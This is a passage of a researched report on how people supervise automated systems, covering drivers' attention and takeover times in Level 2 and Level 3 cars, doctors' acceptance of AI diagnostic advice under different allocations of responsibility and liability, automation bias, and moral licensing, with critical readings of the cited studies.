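The surprise had a broader effect than the training. Afterwards, drivers in every group were more likely to have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and paid less attention to the videos and messages. Their reported trust in the car did not change significantly. Only five trials remained after the surprise, so the study cannot show how long the extra care lasts. In the study of people overseeing AI agents described earlier, a similar improvement shrank as soon as the agent completed a task correctly.

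Several drivers did not brake for the slow vehicle and let the adaptive cruise control slow the car down. They did much the same as the Volvo drivers who crashed, except that their car had a system for slowing down behind other vehicles. Each time waiting for the car to slow down works, drivers have more reason to wait again. Safe-D's *Driver training for automated vehicle technology*, from a US road safety research programme, reports that drivers' behaviour and attitudes changed as they gained experience with driving automation, but their knowledge of the systems stayed the same.

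In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) removed any doubt about whether the car would act. They told 48 drivers in a simulator that the automated car could not detect or respond to any hazard, so they had to monitor the road at all times and take over to avoid a collision. The car did keep to its lane and the speed limit. Each participant made two drives by hand and two with hands-off automation, in daylight and after dark. Each drive included six events, such as a pedestrian walking towards the road, and three of the six turned into real hazards.

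When driving by hand, most participants reacted before a possible hazard became a real one. With automation, they tended to react only once it had, even though the instruction to supervise was about as clear as it could be and came with a reason. But the researchers had also asked participants to keep the automation on as much as possible and to switch it back on promptly after any interruption. Braking early for a pedestrian who might never step off the pavement would have switched it off. Some participants may therefore still have been paying attention, but waited because they were following the researchers' instructions.

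Lee and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers with their hands on the wheel reacted faster to unannounced failures than drivers with their hands off it. This seems to conflict with the Volvo results. The results may differ because drivers can feel some steering failures through the wheel, but holding it doesn't alert them to an obstacle that the car has not detected. If so, a hands-on rule would protect drivers against only some failures.

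In a 40-minute simulator study that Lee and colleagues describe, drivers pressed a button when they noticed a hazard. Overall, they did about as well with Level 2 automation as when driving by hand. But as the drive went on, drivers with automation raised more false alarms and became worse at telling dangerous events from harmless ones. This looks like the loss of sensitivity described earlier with the vigilance decrement.

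Drivers may not notice the change in themselves. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports on a study at Macquarie University in Australia. People using automated driving overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, and they recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand. Such drivers could honestly tell a court that they had been supervising the car.

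### One more reminder of the duty

Users have less to do at Level 3, so it might be easier to get them to do it with a timely reminder. Souders, Agrawal and Peeta (2022), in *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance*, tested this in a simulator with 134 people. All of them watched a video that explained the driver's role at each level of automation and what the simulated Level 3 car could and could not do. For half, the video ended with a reminder that they had to stay attentive to hazards and ready to take over. For the other half, it ended with the possible future benefits of more advanced cars, which the researchers hoped would inflate participants' opinion of the simulated car. Neither the participants nor the experimenter who dealt with them knew who had seen which ending.

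Participants then made three motorway drives of 7 to 10 minutes each while working on number problems on a tablet. The researchers told them their pay would depend on both their safety and the number of problems they completed, but everyone received $45. Each drive ended with a risky situation, and a single chime signalled that the automation might not be able to cope. In the second drive, where a bus hid a broken-down vehicle ahead, three quick chimes followed, signalling the driver to take over.

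The reminder did not reliably change how often or how long people looked at the road, how soon they looked up after the first chime, or how quickly and safely they took over. Three people crashed, and two of them had seen the reminder. The only significant difference was that people who had heard about future benefits reported feeling more familiar with such systems as the experiment went on.

This doesn't rule out a modest benefit from the reminder. The researchers estimate that the group that heard about future benefits initially spent about 14% less time looking at the road than the group with the reminder, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% less to 15% more. More importantly, both groups had already learned the driver's role from the video, so the experiment tests only the effect of an extra reminder. It cannot show how people would behave if nobody had told them their duty.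 Souders and colleagues acknowledge that they had no untrained group for comparison.

The reminder also described the duty confusingly. A Level 3 user may normally stop watching the road, but under the reminder people had to keep watching for hazards, while the promised payment gave them a reason to look at the tablet. Nobody could fully do both. A reminder with exact instructions, such as "Look up at the first chime and take the wheel at the second", might have worked better.

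Whichever ending people had seen, the share of time they spent looking at the road dropped by about 22% with each drive, and they looked up less often. Yet their takeovers became safer. They left more time before a possible collision, and they steered and braked less violently. Souders and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned to divide their attention more efficiently, but also see a sign of growing complacency that could be dangerous in an unfamiliar situation. The three risky situations always came in the same order, so takeovers may have improved because the last situation was easier rather than because of practice.

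Better instructions look more promising in a 2018 simulator study by Körber and colleagues. Forty people used a Level 3 car after an introduction that either raised or lowered their trust in it. The group with higher trust looked at the road less and took back control an average of 1.15 seconds later when a collision was imminent. Six people in that group hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did.

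But as Souders and colleagues point out, the groups also practised differently. The group with lower trust rehearsed a takeover in a critical situation like the one they would face later, while the group with higher trust practised on an empty road with nothing at stake. The crashes could therefore reflect what people had heard about the car, what they had practised, or both. When Souders and colleagues gave both their groups the same practice and varied only the ending of the video, the difference in takeovers disappeared. They also cite an experiment in which printed information about an automated car, similar to a user's manual, did not help people recognise when they needed to take over.

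Practice looks like the more likely explanation. In Virginia, the surprise on the track also changed how drivers behaved, regardless of what they had been told in training. A written duty gives drivers a rule about a situation they have never been in. A driver who has had to brake because the car did not will probably find it easier to believe that this can happen again. This is an inference, because none of these studies compared a clear duty alone with practice alone.

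### When drivers may look away

Some people keep watching the road after researchers tell them they don't have to. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (2026), Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues studied professional driving assessors, who train future driving examiners in the Netherlands. The assessors sat in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road on a screen, while a hidden driver at the front drove through real traffic jams. The researchers told them that while the system was active, they could take their hands off the wheel, their feet off the pedals and their eyes off the road, as long as they were ready to take over when the system prompted them.

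The eight assessors whose recordings the researchers could use generally stayed attentive, even though Level 3 did not require them to watch the road. They watched the traffic, remained physically ready to drive, tried to work out why the car acted as it did, and saw a need to step in early to keep traffic moving. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that this behaviour blurs the distinction between Level 3 and Level 2, which does require drivers to watch the road.

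Ordinary drivers may be less careful than these assessors, who judge other people's driving for a living and used the system only briefly. The researchers also asked the assessors to describe their thoughts and observations aloud throughout the drive, which is hard to do while reading. The system could not leave the motorway, so the assessors also had to notice when their exit was coming and take over without a request. In the simulator study by Souders and colleagues, participants with a paid task on a tablet looked at the road less and less. People seem to use their freedom to look away when they have something worth doing.

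What drivers do while the car drives itself affects how well they return to driving. *Non-driving related tasks in the context of Level 3 driving automation* (Shi, 2024) treats a takeover as a switch from one mental task to another. Shi combined a meta-analysis with two road studies in which a second driver secretly controlled the car from the back. People took over sooner, and with more time left before a collision, when the mental demands of their previous activity were similar to those of driving.

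The method Shi describes gives lawmakers only limited help in deciding which activities to allow because, as Shi stresses, it can rank activities against each other but can't establish that any of them is suitable. A rule about what people hold in their hands would be easier to write. A meta-analysis of 129 takeover studies, which Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite, found that people responded faster when they were not holding a device, when the situation was more urgent, and when the takeover request combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. Users could easily understand and follow a ban on hand-held phones during automated driving, but the finding comes from comparing different studies and does not prove that a ban would prevent crashes.

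### How long attention takes to return

A takeover request marks a clear moment to act, but users' attention returns gradually. *Legal issues in automated vehicles* (Pattinson, Chen and Basu, 2020) cites research in which people needed as little as 1.5 seconds to put aside another activity and grip the steering wheel, and other studies in which they needed 8 to 40 seconds to refocus on driving. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a more recent study with a hidden driver, in which it took at least 15 seconds before drivers were looking at the road ahead as much as they do in normal driving.

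The table compares these times with the ten seconds that the UN rule for Level 3 cars normally allows. The distances are for a car travelling at 130 km/h.

| Event | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Driver grips the wheel, in the fastest case cited by Pattinson and colleagues | 1.5 seconds | 54 metres |
| Driver refocuses on driving, shortest estimate | 8 seconds | 289 metres |
| Car may normally begin to stop if the driver has not responded | 10 seconds | 361 metres |
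| Driver's visual attention to the road returns to normal, as cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues | At least 15 seconds | At least 542 metres |
| Driver refocuses on driving, longest estimate | 40 seconds | 1,444 metres |

These figures measure different things, and the 40 seconds is not the time a person needs before they can steer. Many drivers can keep a car in its lane long before they have a full picture of the traffic around them. So a user can take over within ten seconds, as the duty requires, and still be less attentive than someone who had been driving all along. If another car cuts in just after the takeover, that user is in charge but poorly prepared to respond.

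An experiment summarised by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) had similar results. At Level 3, drivers adjusted their posture to prepare for taking over while their attention shifted, and their steering became less steady. Pattinson and colleagues add that drivers may misjudge their own readiness. A rule telling people to take over "when ready" would depend on that judgement.

More reassuringly, studies reviewed by Bazilinskyy and colleagues found that people respond faster on real roads than in simulators, and become faster over several rides. Age seems to matter little. The meta-analysis of 129 studies found no consistent effect, and older participants in the study by Souders and colleagues took only about a third of a second longer than people 40 years younger. Most of the participants were young, however, so we can conclude little about the oldest drivers. A fast response may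 also be a poor one, because people react sooner in urgent situations, when they have the least time to look around before they steer.

### Knowing which duty applies

Cars that offer both Level 2 and Level 3 create another difficulty, because the driver's duty can change several times during a journey. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) studied this with 16 drivers on a public highway near Gothenburg, Sweden. All drove daily and had used adaptive cruise control. Level 2 was available throughout the 45-minute drive. A hidden driver in the back seat simulated Level 3, which was available for about eight minutes in each direction.

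The researchers explained the systems by email beforehand and again in the car, where they stressed what drivers had to do at each level. Halfway through, the researchers switched the display. One display showed only the most essential information for each mode. The other, a redesign, gave clearer cues about what the car could do and what the driver was responsible for at that moment.

Drivers made mistakes with both displays, including about which mode was active. Novakazi and colleagues trace many of these errors to ideas about automated driving that people had before they got into the car. The study was small and not designed to compare how well the two displays worked, so it can't rule out that the redesign prevented some errors. But the redesign did not prevent all of them, even among people who had just heard both duties explained.

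Some of these mistakes matter more than others. A driver who believes Level 3 is active when the car is at Level 2 may start reading and leave nobody watching the road. The opposite mistake is only inconvenient, since the driver keeps watching when there is no need to. The most dangerous confusion may come after a takeover. In this experiment, drivers who took over from Level 3 returned to fully manual driving, not Level 2. Someone who assumed the car was still helping to steer could let it drift out of the lane.

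Drivers who are unsure which mode is active would therefore do best to assume the stricter duty, much as the Dutch assessors did. But if they have to do this often, they lose most of the benefit of Level 3. Current systems make this more likely because they work only in narrow conditions. Bazilinskyy and colleagues list poor weather, roadworks, tunnels, merging traffic and darkness among the reasons a car may hand back control. They also report that some manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 systems because of these limits, high costs and low demand.

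Displaying the duty more prominently may not be enough. Pattinson and colleagues expect carmakers to show drivers their responsibilities on a screen in the car, and perhaps ask them to press "I agree" before they set off. They doubt drivers would take much of this in. People routinely accept online terms without understanding them, and some ignore even the safety videos on planes. These examples are not about driving, and a driver may take a warning about a crash more seriously than a privacy notice. Still, pressing a button would be poor evidence that a driver understood the duty. Pattinson and colleagues argue that courts might refuse to treat it as valid consent to the risks, and they recommend specialised driver training.

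Drivers' sense of responsibility can also differ from the responsibility the rules assign them. *Who's in charge?* (Erhardsson and Lidander, 2020), a master's thesis written with Volvo, examined this difference in cars with both Level 2 and Level 4 automation. It used data from an earlier Volvo study and interviews with frequent users of a Level 2 system. Drivers' sense of responsibility depended on the surroundings, how much control they felt they had, their trust in the car, and their experience and expectations. The students also designed symbols to show drivers when they were responsible, but concluded that a symbol alone could not make this clear.

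One responsibility they identified was to monitor the situations that drivers trusted the car less to handle. A Level 2 driver has to monitor every situation, although focusing on the less trusted ones is a sensible way to ration attention. Someone who watches closely at a busy junction and relaxes on an open road will be least prepared if the car fails where it has always coped before. For example, the Volvo drivers' cars had coped for half an hour before the obstacle appeared.

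## How do doctors use AI advice when they know who will be blamed?

Doctors should find it easier than drivers to act on a clear statement of who is responsible. A driver may have only two seconds to notice that the car isn't going to brake, while a doctor who receives a diagnosis from an AI system can usually reread the notes before acting on it. Doctors also have a professional duty to the patient, whatever the software recommends.

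### Four ways to divide responsibility

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested such statements on licensed hospital doctors in China. Liu and Wu recruited 105 doctors through an online research platform, randomly assigned them to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each group. All the doctors diagnosed the same ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from China's medical licensing examination.

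For each case, doctors gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it. They then saw a diagnosis and explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-5.2). Doctors could keep or change their original diagnosis if the two differed, and otherwise moved on to the next case.

The table gives the message for each group, following the protocol of the same title in the ISRCTN trial registry. The calibration score measures the gap between doctors' confidence and their accuracy, so a lower score is better.

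| Group | Message about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | The doctor has "sole responsibility for the final diagnostic decision", with or without AI | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | The doctor and the AI system share responsibility equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | When the diagnoses differ, "actively verify the information and take responsibility for the final decision" | 71.7% | 0.040 |

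Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy, probably because doctors are normally responsible for their diagnoses and the control group had already assumed they were. The equal responsibility group was about ten percentage points less accurate than the control group, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but its calibration was clearly worse. The dynamic group correctly diagnosed an average of 1.25 more cases out of ten than the control group.

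Doctors in both the full and dynamic groups had to answer for the final diagnosis, but the groups' results differed by 12 percentage points. This suggests that a reminder at the moment of disagreement can have more effect than a general statement about who is to blame.

However, according to the protocol, doctors in the dynamic group also saw how confident the AI system was. The protocol mentions no such display for the other groups, although Liu and Wu describe the division of responsibility as the only thing that varied. A doctor who learns that the AI is 95% confident has a good reason to accept its advice, whoever is responsible, so the confidence display could explain some or all of the improvement.

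It is also unclear whether the doctors became better at catching the AI's mistakes, because Liu and Wu do not separate changes of diagnosis that followed correct advice from those that followed wrong advice. The equal and dynamic groups both agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the other two groups, and they did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. All four groups started with similar accuracy, yet the equal group finished 22 points behind the dynamic group. That gap is hard to explain unless the equal group accepted far more wrong advice or rejected far more correct advice.

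GPT-5.2 would probably get most licensing questions right. If it was right 90% of the time, a doctor who accepted all its advice would have scored 90%, well above every group's average. In that case, the dynamic prompt might have worked by persuading doctors to accept good advice, which is useful but different from supervising the AI more carefully.

### How far to trust the trial

With 24 doctors in each group, a simple comparison between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The 95% confidence interval for full responsibility runs from 9 points worse than the control group to 10 points better. A hospital would care about an effect of that size in either direction, so the trial does not show that full responsibility is useless. The dynamic group's gain of 12.5 points is close to the smallest the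 trial could reliably detect, and small trials that find an effect tend to overestimate it.

Liu and Wu define calibration as the absolute difference between confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy, which is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The average score of 0.04 is puzzling if they calculated it case by case, because doctors would need to be almost certain of every correct diagnosis and have almost no confidence in every wrong one. A doctor who was always fully confident and right 72% of the time would score 0.28. Liu and Wu more likely compared each doctor's average confidence with the share of cases that doctor got right. A low score would then show that doctors knew roughly how many diagnoses were correct, but not which ones.

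The cases were also very different from ordinary practice. ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the session took about ten minutes, which leaves less than a minute for each case. Doctors had no patient to examine and no test to order, so they could do little more to "verify" than reread a paragraph. Nobody could sue them. Liu and Wu warn that doctors might start to ignore prompts they saw every day.

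The conduct of the trial also raises questions. Liu and Wu filed their plan on a preregistration site, but entered the trial in a clinical registry only after it had ended. The journal's editor accepted this and advised readers to treat claims about the main outcomes carefully. According to the registry, the first enrolment was on 1 December 2025, nearly four weeks before the ethics approval. Each of the four groups had exactly 24 doctors, which would happen only about once in 900 attempts with the simple randomisation the paper describes, so the platform may have balanced the groups some other way.

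A better trial would show every group the same information about the AI's confidence, include a known number of wrong recommendations, and report separately how doctors responded to good and bad advice.

### What jurors blame doctors for

Liu and Wu told doctors who was responsible, but a wrong diagnosis had no consequences. In the United States, a jury may decide whether a doctor's care was reasonable. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury decides, but both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

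Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each person read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. Her doctor either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms her in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

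In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with adults in the United States and Germany and with 248 German doctors. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so doctors' opinions of one another carry more weight there. The table arranges both studies' ratings by the dose the patient received.

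| Who judged, and when | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Nonstandard dose, as AI advised | Nonstandard dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, acting against the AI's advice lowered the doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the patient received, while giving a nonstandard dose lowered it by 0.68. Among US adults in 2023, acting against the advice lowered the rating by 0.42 points, still more than the 0.29 for a nonstandard dose. The later study worded its question differently and asked people to imagine a lawsuit, so the smaller drop may not mean that opinions had changed.

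Doctors cannot choose what the AI recommends, only whether to follow it. Jurors prefer doctors to give the standard dose and to follow the AI's advice. Both preferences favour accepting when the AI recommends the standard dose, but they conflict and nearly cancel out when it recommends a nonstandard one. In the later study, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting a nonstandard recommendation as about equally reasonable. Both teams conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI.

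This conclusion is less reassuring for supervision. Human checks are meant to catch outputs like a dose five times the usual one, yet in 2020 people thought slightly better of a doctor who gave that dose on the AI's advice than of one who refused to give it.

The stories also include only decisions that turned out badly. In every story where the doctor rejected the advice, the AI appeared to have been right. A doctor who correctly refuses a dangerous dose prevents the harm, so there is no lawsuit for a juror to hear. Unlike these participants, real jurors would also hear expert witnesses argue for each side.

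### The cost of disagreeing with a correct AI

Radiologists face a similar penalty when software finds something they miss. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The other had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after treatment was delayed.

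In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient against the radiologist when the story did not mention AI. Nearly three quarters did so when the AI had found the bleed, and half did when the AI had missed it too. In that last case, the share fell to a third when participants learned how often the AI wrongly calls a scan clear.

The same team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects how people judge a mistake. According to the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about another brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged but the radiologist had missed. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist had read it first without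 the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did.

The second reading didn't help the patient in this story, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Participants may have blamed the radiologist less because of the extra effort, or because they thought an independent first opinion showed proper care. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the radiologist who first read the scan without the AI also read it twice. AJMC (2026), a journal of managed care, adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI also misses the problem. Bernstein told AJMC that reading every scan twice would take longer.

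Doctors may not diagnose more accurately if they read the case before seeing the AI's opinion. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Reading the case first keeps doctors from copying the AI, but it also commits them to a view, which they may then defend, as participants did in the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues.

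These verdicts give radiologists a reason to defer to the AI. Suppose a radiologist thinks a scan the AI flagged has a 10% chance of showing a real bleed, and that every missed bleed leads to a trial. Reporting the scan as clear then carries a 7.5% chance of losing in court, compared with 5.6% if no AI had been involved. Reading the scan twice would lower the risk to 5.3%. Accepting a false alarm is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit, so the radiologist must be surer that the AI is wrong before overriding it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary tests, and everyone shares the expense.

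When the AI flags nothing, however, a radiologist has a little less reason to search hard for a bleed. Participants blamed radiologists slightly less for missing a bleed that the AI also missed than for missing one without using AI. Participants who knew the AI's error rate blamed them much less.

All these studies measure how the public assigns blame, so any conclusion from them about doctors' behaviour is an inference. Doctors do worry about being blamed. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a set of interviews on AI in psychiatry, one participant expected that a suicide would be the psychiatrist's fault even if the psychiatrist had trusted the machine. Others feared legal trouble if they departed from its recommendations. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist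 to bear legal responsibility for an AI system's mistakes, while another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer. The paper also notes that some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. A patient's lawyer could use such a record to show that the radiologist had ignored a warning.

But doctors who worry about liability may still override AI. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (2026) followed the introduction of software that prioritises chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service. Beforehand, liability was the radiologists' main legal and ethical concern, and some were at first wary of disagreeing with the software. They soon became comfortable overriding it because they could also see the patient's history and earlier images. The study interviewed only a few radiologists, and they might underestimate how much the software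 influences them. Their experience may also differ from that of American radiologists, who can face juries in malpractice cases.

### How much wrong advice doctors accept

Doctors in experiments often accept wrong advice, even though they know diagnosis is their job. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

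Explicitly telling people to check does not solve the problem. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe medicines on a simulated hospital system. They told the students that the system's alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should "always double check" using its built-in drug reference. Each scenario contained one dangerous prescription. Without any alerts, students missed it 49% of the time. When the system failed to flag it and raised a false alarm about a safe medicine instead, they missed it 78% of the time and withheld the safe medicine 64% of the time.

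The instruction specified what to do and where to look, and the reference was always available. Every student received the instruction, so the experiment can't show how many more mistakes they would have made without it. As with Skitka's students, an instruction to double-check alerts helped little when no alert appeared.

The number of errors that AI adds depends on whether it fails on cases that doctors would have got right without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without a working AI system. It analyzes 120 diagnoses in which the AI was wrong. The pathologists' final answer matched the AI's mistake in 93 of them (77.5%), but in 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, a pathologist who had been right alone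 adopted the AI's mistake, so the 77.5% figure on its own would overstate automation bias.

The two designs probably explain much of the difference. Dratsch and colleagues chose which suggestions would be wrong, and radiologists could read most of those mammograms correctly without help. The lung system made its own mistakes, mostly in cases that pathologists also found hard. Planted errors may exaggerate how often AI misleads doctors in practice. But when doctors and AI fail on the same cases, the doctor catches fewer of the AI's errors than you would expect from their separate error rates. If each misses 10% of cancers, both miss 1% when their errors are independent and 10% when they always miss the same ones.

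Chatbots raise a further problem because they can present arguments for their answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with a chatbot's help, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When a doctor's first answer was right and the chatbot's was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 65% of the time. The rate was 92% when the chatbot's answer had no supporting citation and 35% when it had one.

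Doctors also accepted correct advice more often when it came with citations (77%, compared with 34% without). The citations seem to have made the advice more persuasive without helping doctors tell good advice from bad. The study compared answers that happened to have citations with answers that did not, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Still, the result raises doubts about rules such as the FDA's test, which rely on doctors being able to review the basis for a recommendation.

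Other studies suggest that AI affects less experienced doctors the most, whether it helps or harms. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites an experiment in which wrong advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI.

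Doctors also reject advice that would have helped. *AI Consilium* summarises a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself.

### Does liability make doctors defensive?

Critics of full liability argue that it leads doctors to protect themselves at the patient's expense. A doctor who will take all the blame for a mistake has little reason to change a diagnosis on an AI's advice. *Clinical significance, challenges and limitations in using artificial intelligence for electrocardiography-based diagnosis* (2022) suggests that malpractice law may encourage some doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already think.

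Patients could lose a lot if doctors used AI only to confirm their own diagnoses. In the lung trial, pathologists with AI support corrected 477 diagnoses that they had got wrong without it, about 9% of the total. They would not have made those corrections if they had used the system only for confirmation.

The evidence that liability causes this kind of defensiveness is thin. Liu and Wu also argue that it does, but the study they cite is about recruiting emergency services for research on drug overdoses. In their own trial, doctors told they were fully responsible were as accurate as doctors told nothing about responsibility. The experiments with mock jurors also count against the argument, since people mostly blamed doctors less for following the AI than for rejecting it. A doctor who knew those results and wanted to avoid being sued would accept standard advice and follow up every warning.

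Some of this caution, however, is good for patients. A doctor who forms an opinion before consulting the AI gives the patient two opinions. Doctors also have information that the software lacks, as the British radiologists pointed out, and those who expect to answer for the result have a reason to use that information. Following up an AI's warning when in doubt will sometimes save a life.

The benefits and harms of accepting AI advice to avoid blame depend on the setting. Suppose an AI system flags 140 of 1,000 head scans, and 45 of those 140 show a real bleed. A radiologist who relies on their own judgement correctly dismisses 90 of the 95 false alarms but also wrongly dismisses three real bleeds. A radiologist who accepts every flag to avoid blame catches those three bleeds but also accepts 90 more false alarms, or 30 for each additional bleed caught.

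Many patients would accept a false alarm if it led only to a second scan. But when a patient has stroke symptoms, a false alarm about a bleed could lead doctors to withhold t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make bleeding worse, when the patient needs it. The patient in the 2026 juror study had stroke symptoms, and doctors gave t-PA because the bleed was missed. The jurors never judged the mistake of wrongly withholding the drug, because the bleed was real in every version of the case.

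## Does a division of responsibility lead people to relax?

In Liu and Wu's trial, the doctors who shared responsibility equally with an AI system gave fewer correct final diagnoses than any other group. They may have relaxed because they were no longer solely to blame. But people who work with a machine can relax for at least three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

In moral licensing, people who have done something good feel entitled to be less careful afterwards. A radiologist who has signed a pledge to check every scan, or has just read one thoroughly, might skim the next. People may also check less because they hold the machine responsible for the outcome. Or they may rely on the machine rationally, because it is better at the task than they are and their interference would add mistakes.

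All of these lead to fewer checks, so an experimenter can't tell them apart by counting checks and would have to make one change at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies.

| Change | Moral licensing | Shifted responsibility | Rational reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user first does something good | Less checking | No change | No change |
| The user hears that the machine is responsible, but their own penalty stays the same | No change | Less checking | No change |
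| The machine becomes more accurate, and the user can see this | No change | No change | Less checking |

It is hard to make these changes without also changing how reliable users think the machine is. A user who checks thoroughly and finds no errors also learns that the machine is reliable, so checking less afterwards could be rational. To test licensing, the experimenter needs a good deed that reveals nothing about the machine, such as carefully checking the output of a different system. Users who are told that the machine is responsible might also infer that somebody has great confidence in it.

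The number of mistakes matters as well as the number of checks. Checking less should not lead to more mistakes overall if people do it because the machine is better than they are, but if they do it because they feel entitled to, they will miss mistakes they could have caught.

### Moral licensing

*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiments on prejudice with which Monin and Miller started this line of research in 2001. In one, participants judged either blatantly sexist or milder statements about women. Men who had the chance to reject the blatant statements were later more inclined to say that a stereotypically male job suited men better than were men who judged the milder ones. Women's answers hardly differed between the two conditions. In another experiment, participants chose the best of five job applicants. When the outstanding applicant was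 a woman or a Black man rather than a white man, participants afterwards expressed a stronger preference for men or white people in a different job.

Psychologists have two explanations for why people may behave worse after behaving well. People may feel that good deeds earn them moral credits that excuse later lapses. Or good deeds may serve as credentials that make a doubtful act look innocent. A recruiter who has carefully checked 40 applications might skip checking the 41st because they feel they have earned a rest, or because they think of themselves as thorough and so see skipping the check as efficient.

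Early meta-analyses found a small effect. In 2015, Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies and estimated that people who had done something good behaved worse than a comparison group by 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the first group would behave worse than one from the second about 59% of the time, rather than the 50% expected with no effect.

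But researchers and journals publish significant results more readily than null results, which inflates the average. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected a later set of studies for this in two ways. One method checks whether smaller, less precise studies report larger effects and estimates what a perfectly precise study would find, which left no licensing effect (−0.05). The other estimates how likely non-significant results are to be published and adjusts the average accordingly, which left an effect of 0.18. Kuper and Bott think the first figure may be too low and the second too high.

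Attempts to repeat the experiments have found weaker evidence of licensing. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, randomly sampled licensing experiments that could be run online and repeated them with samples two and a half times as large. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the replications. Another 20% of the replications showed the opposite effect, in which people who had behaved well then behaved better than the comparison group. Xiao and colleagues repeated Monin and Miller's hiring experiment online with 932 people and found almost no effect for ethnicity and a reversed effect for gender.

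Online experiments may fail to find moral licensing because nobody is watching the participants. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared the results according to whether other people could see what participants did. In their view, people who behave well in front of others earn a good reputation, which lets them behave slightly worse without losing it. Participants alone at a computer have little chance to earn that reputation.

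| Experiments | Effect before correction for publication bias | Effect after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.21 | Close to zero |
| Nobody watching | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others present, but not watching directly | 0.27 | Close to zero |
| Somebody watching | 0.65 | 0.51 |

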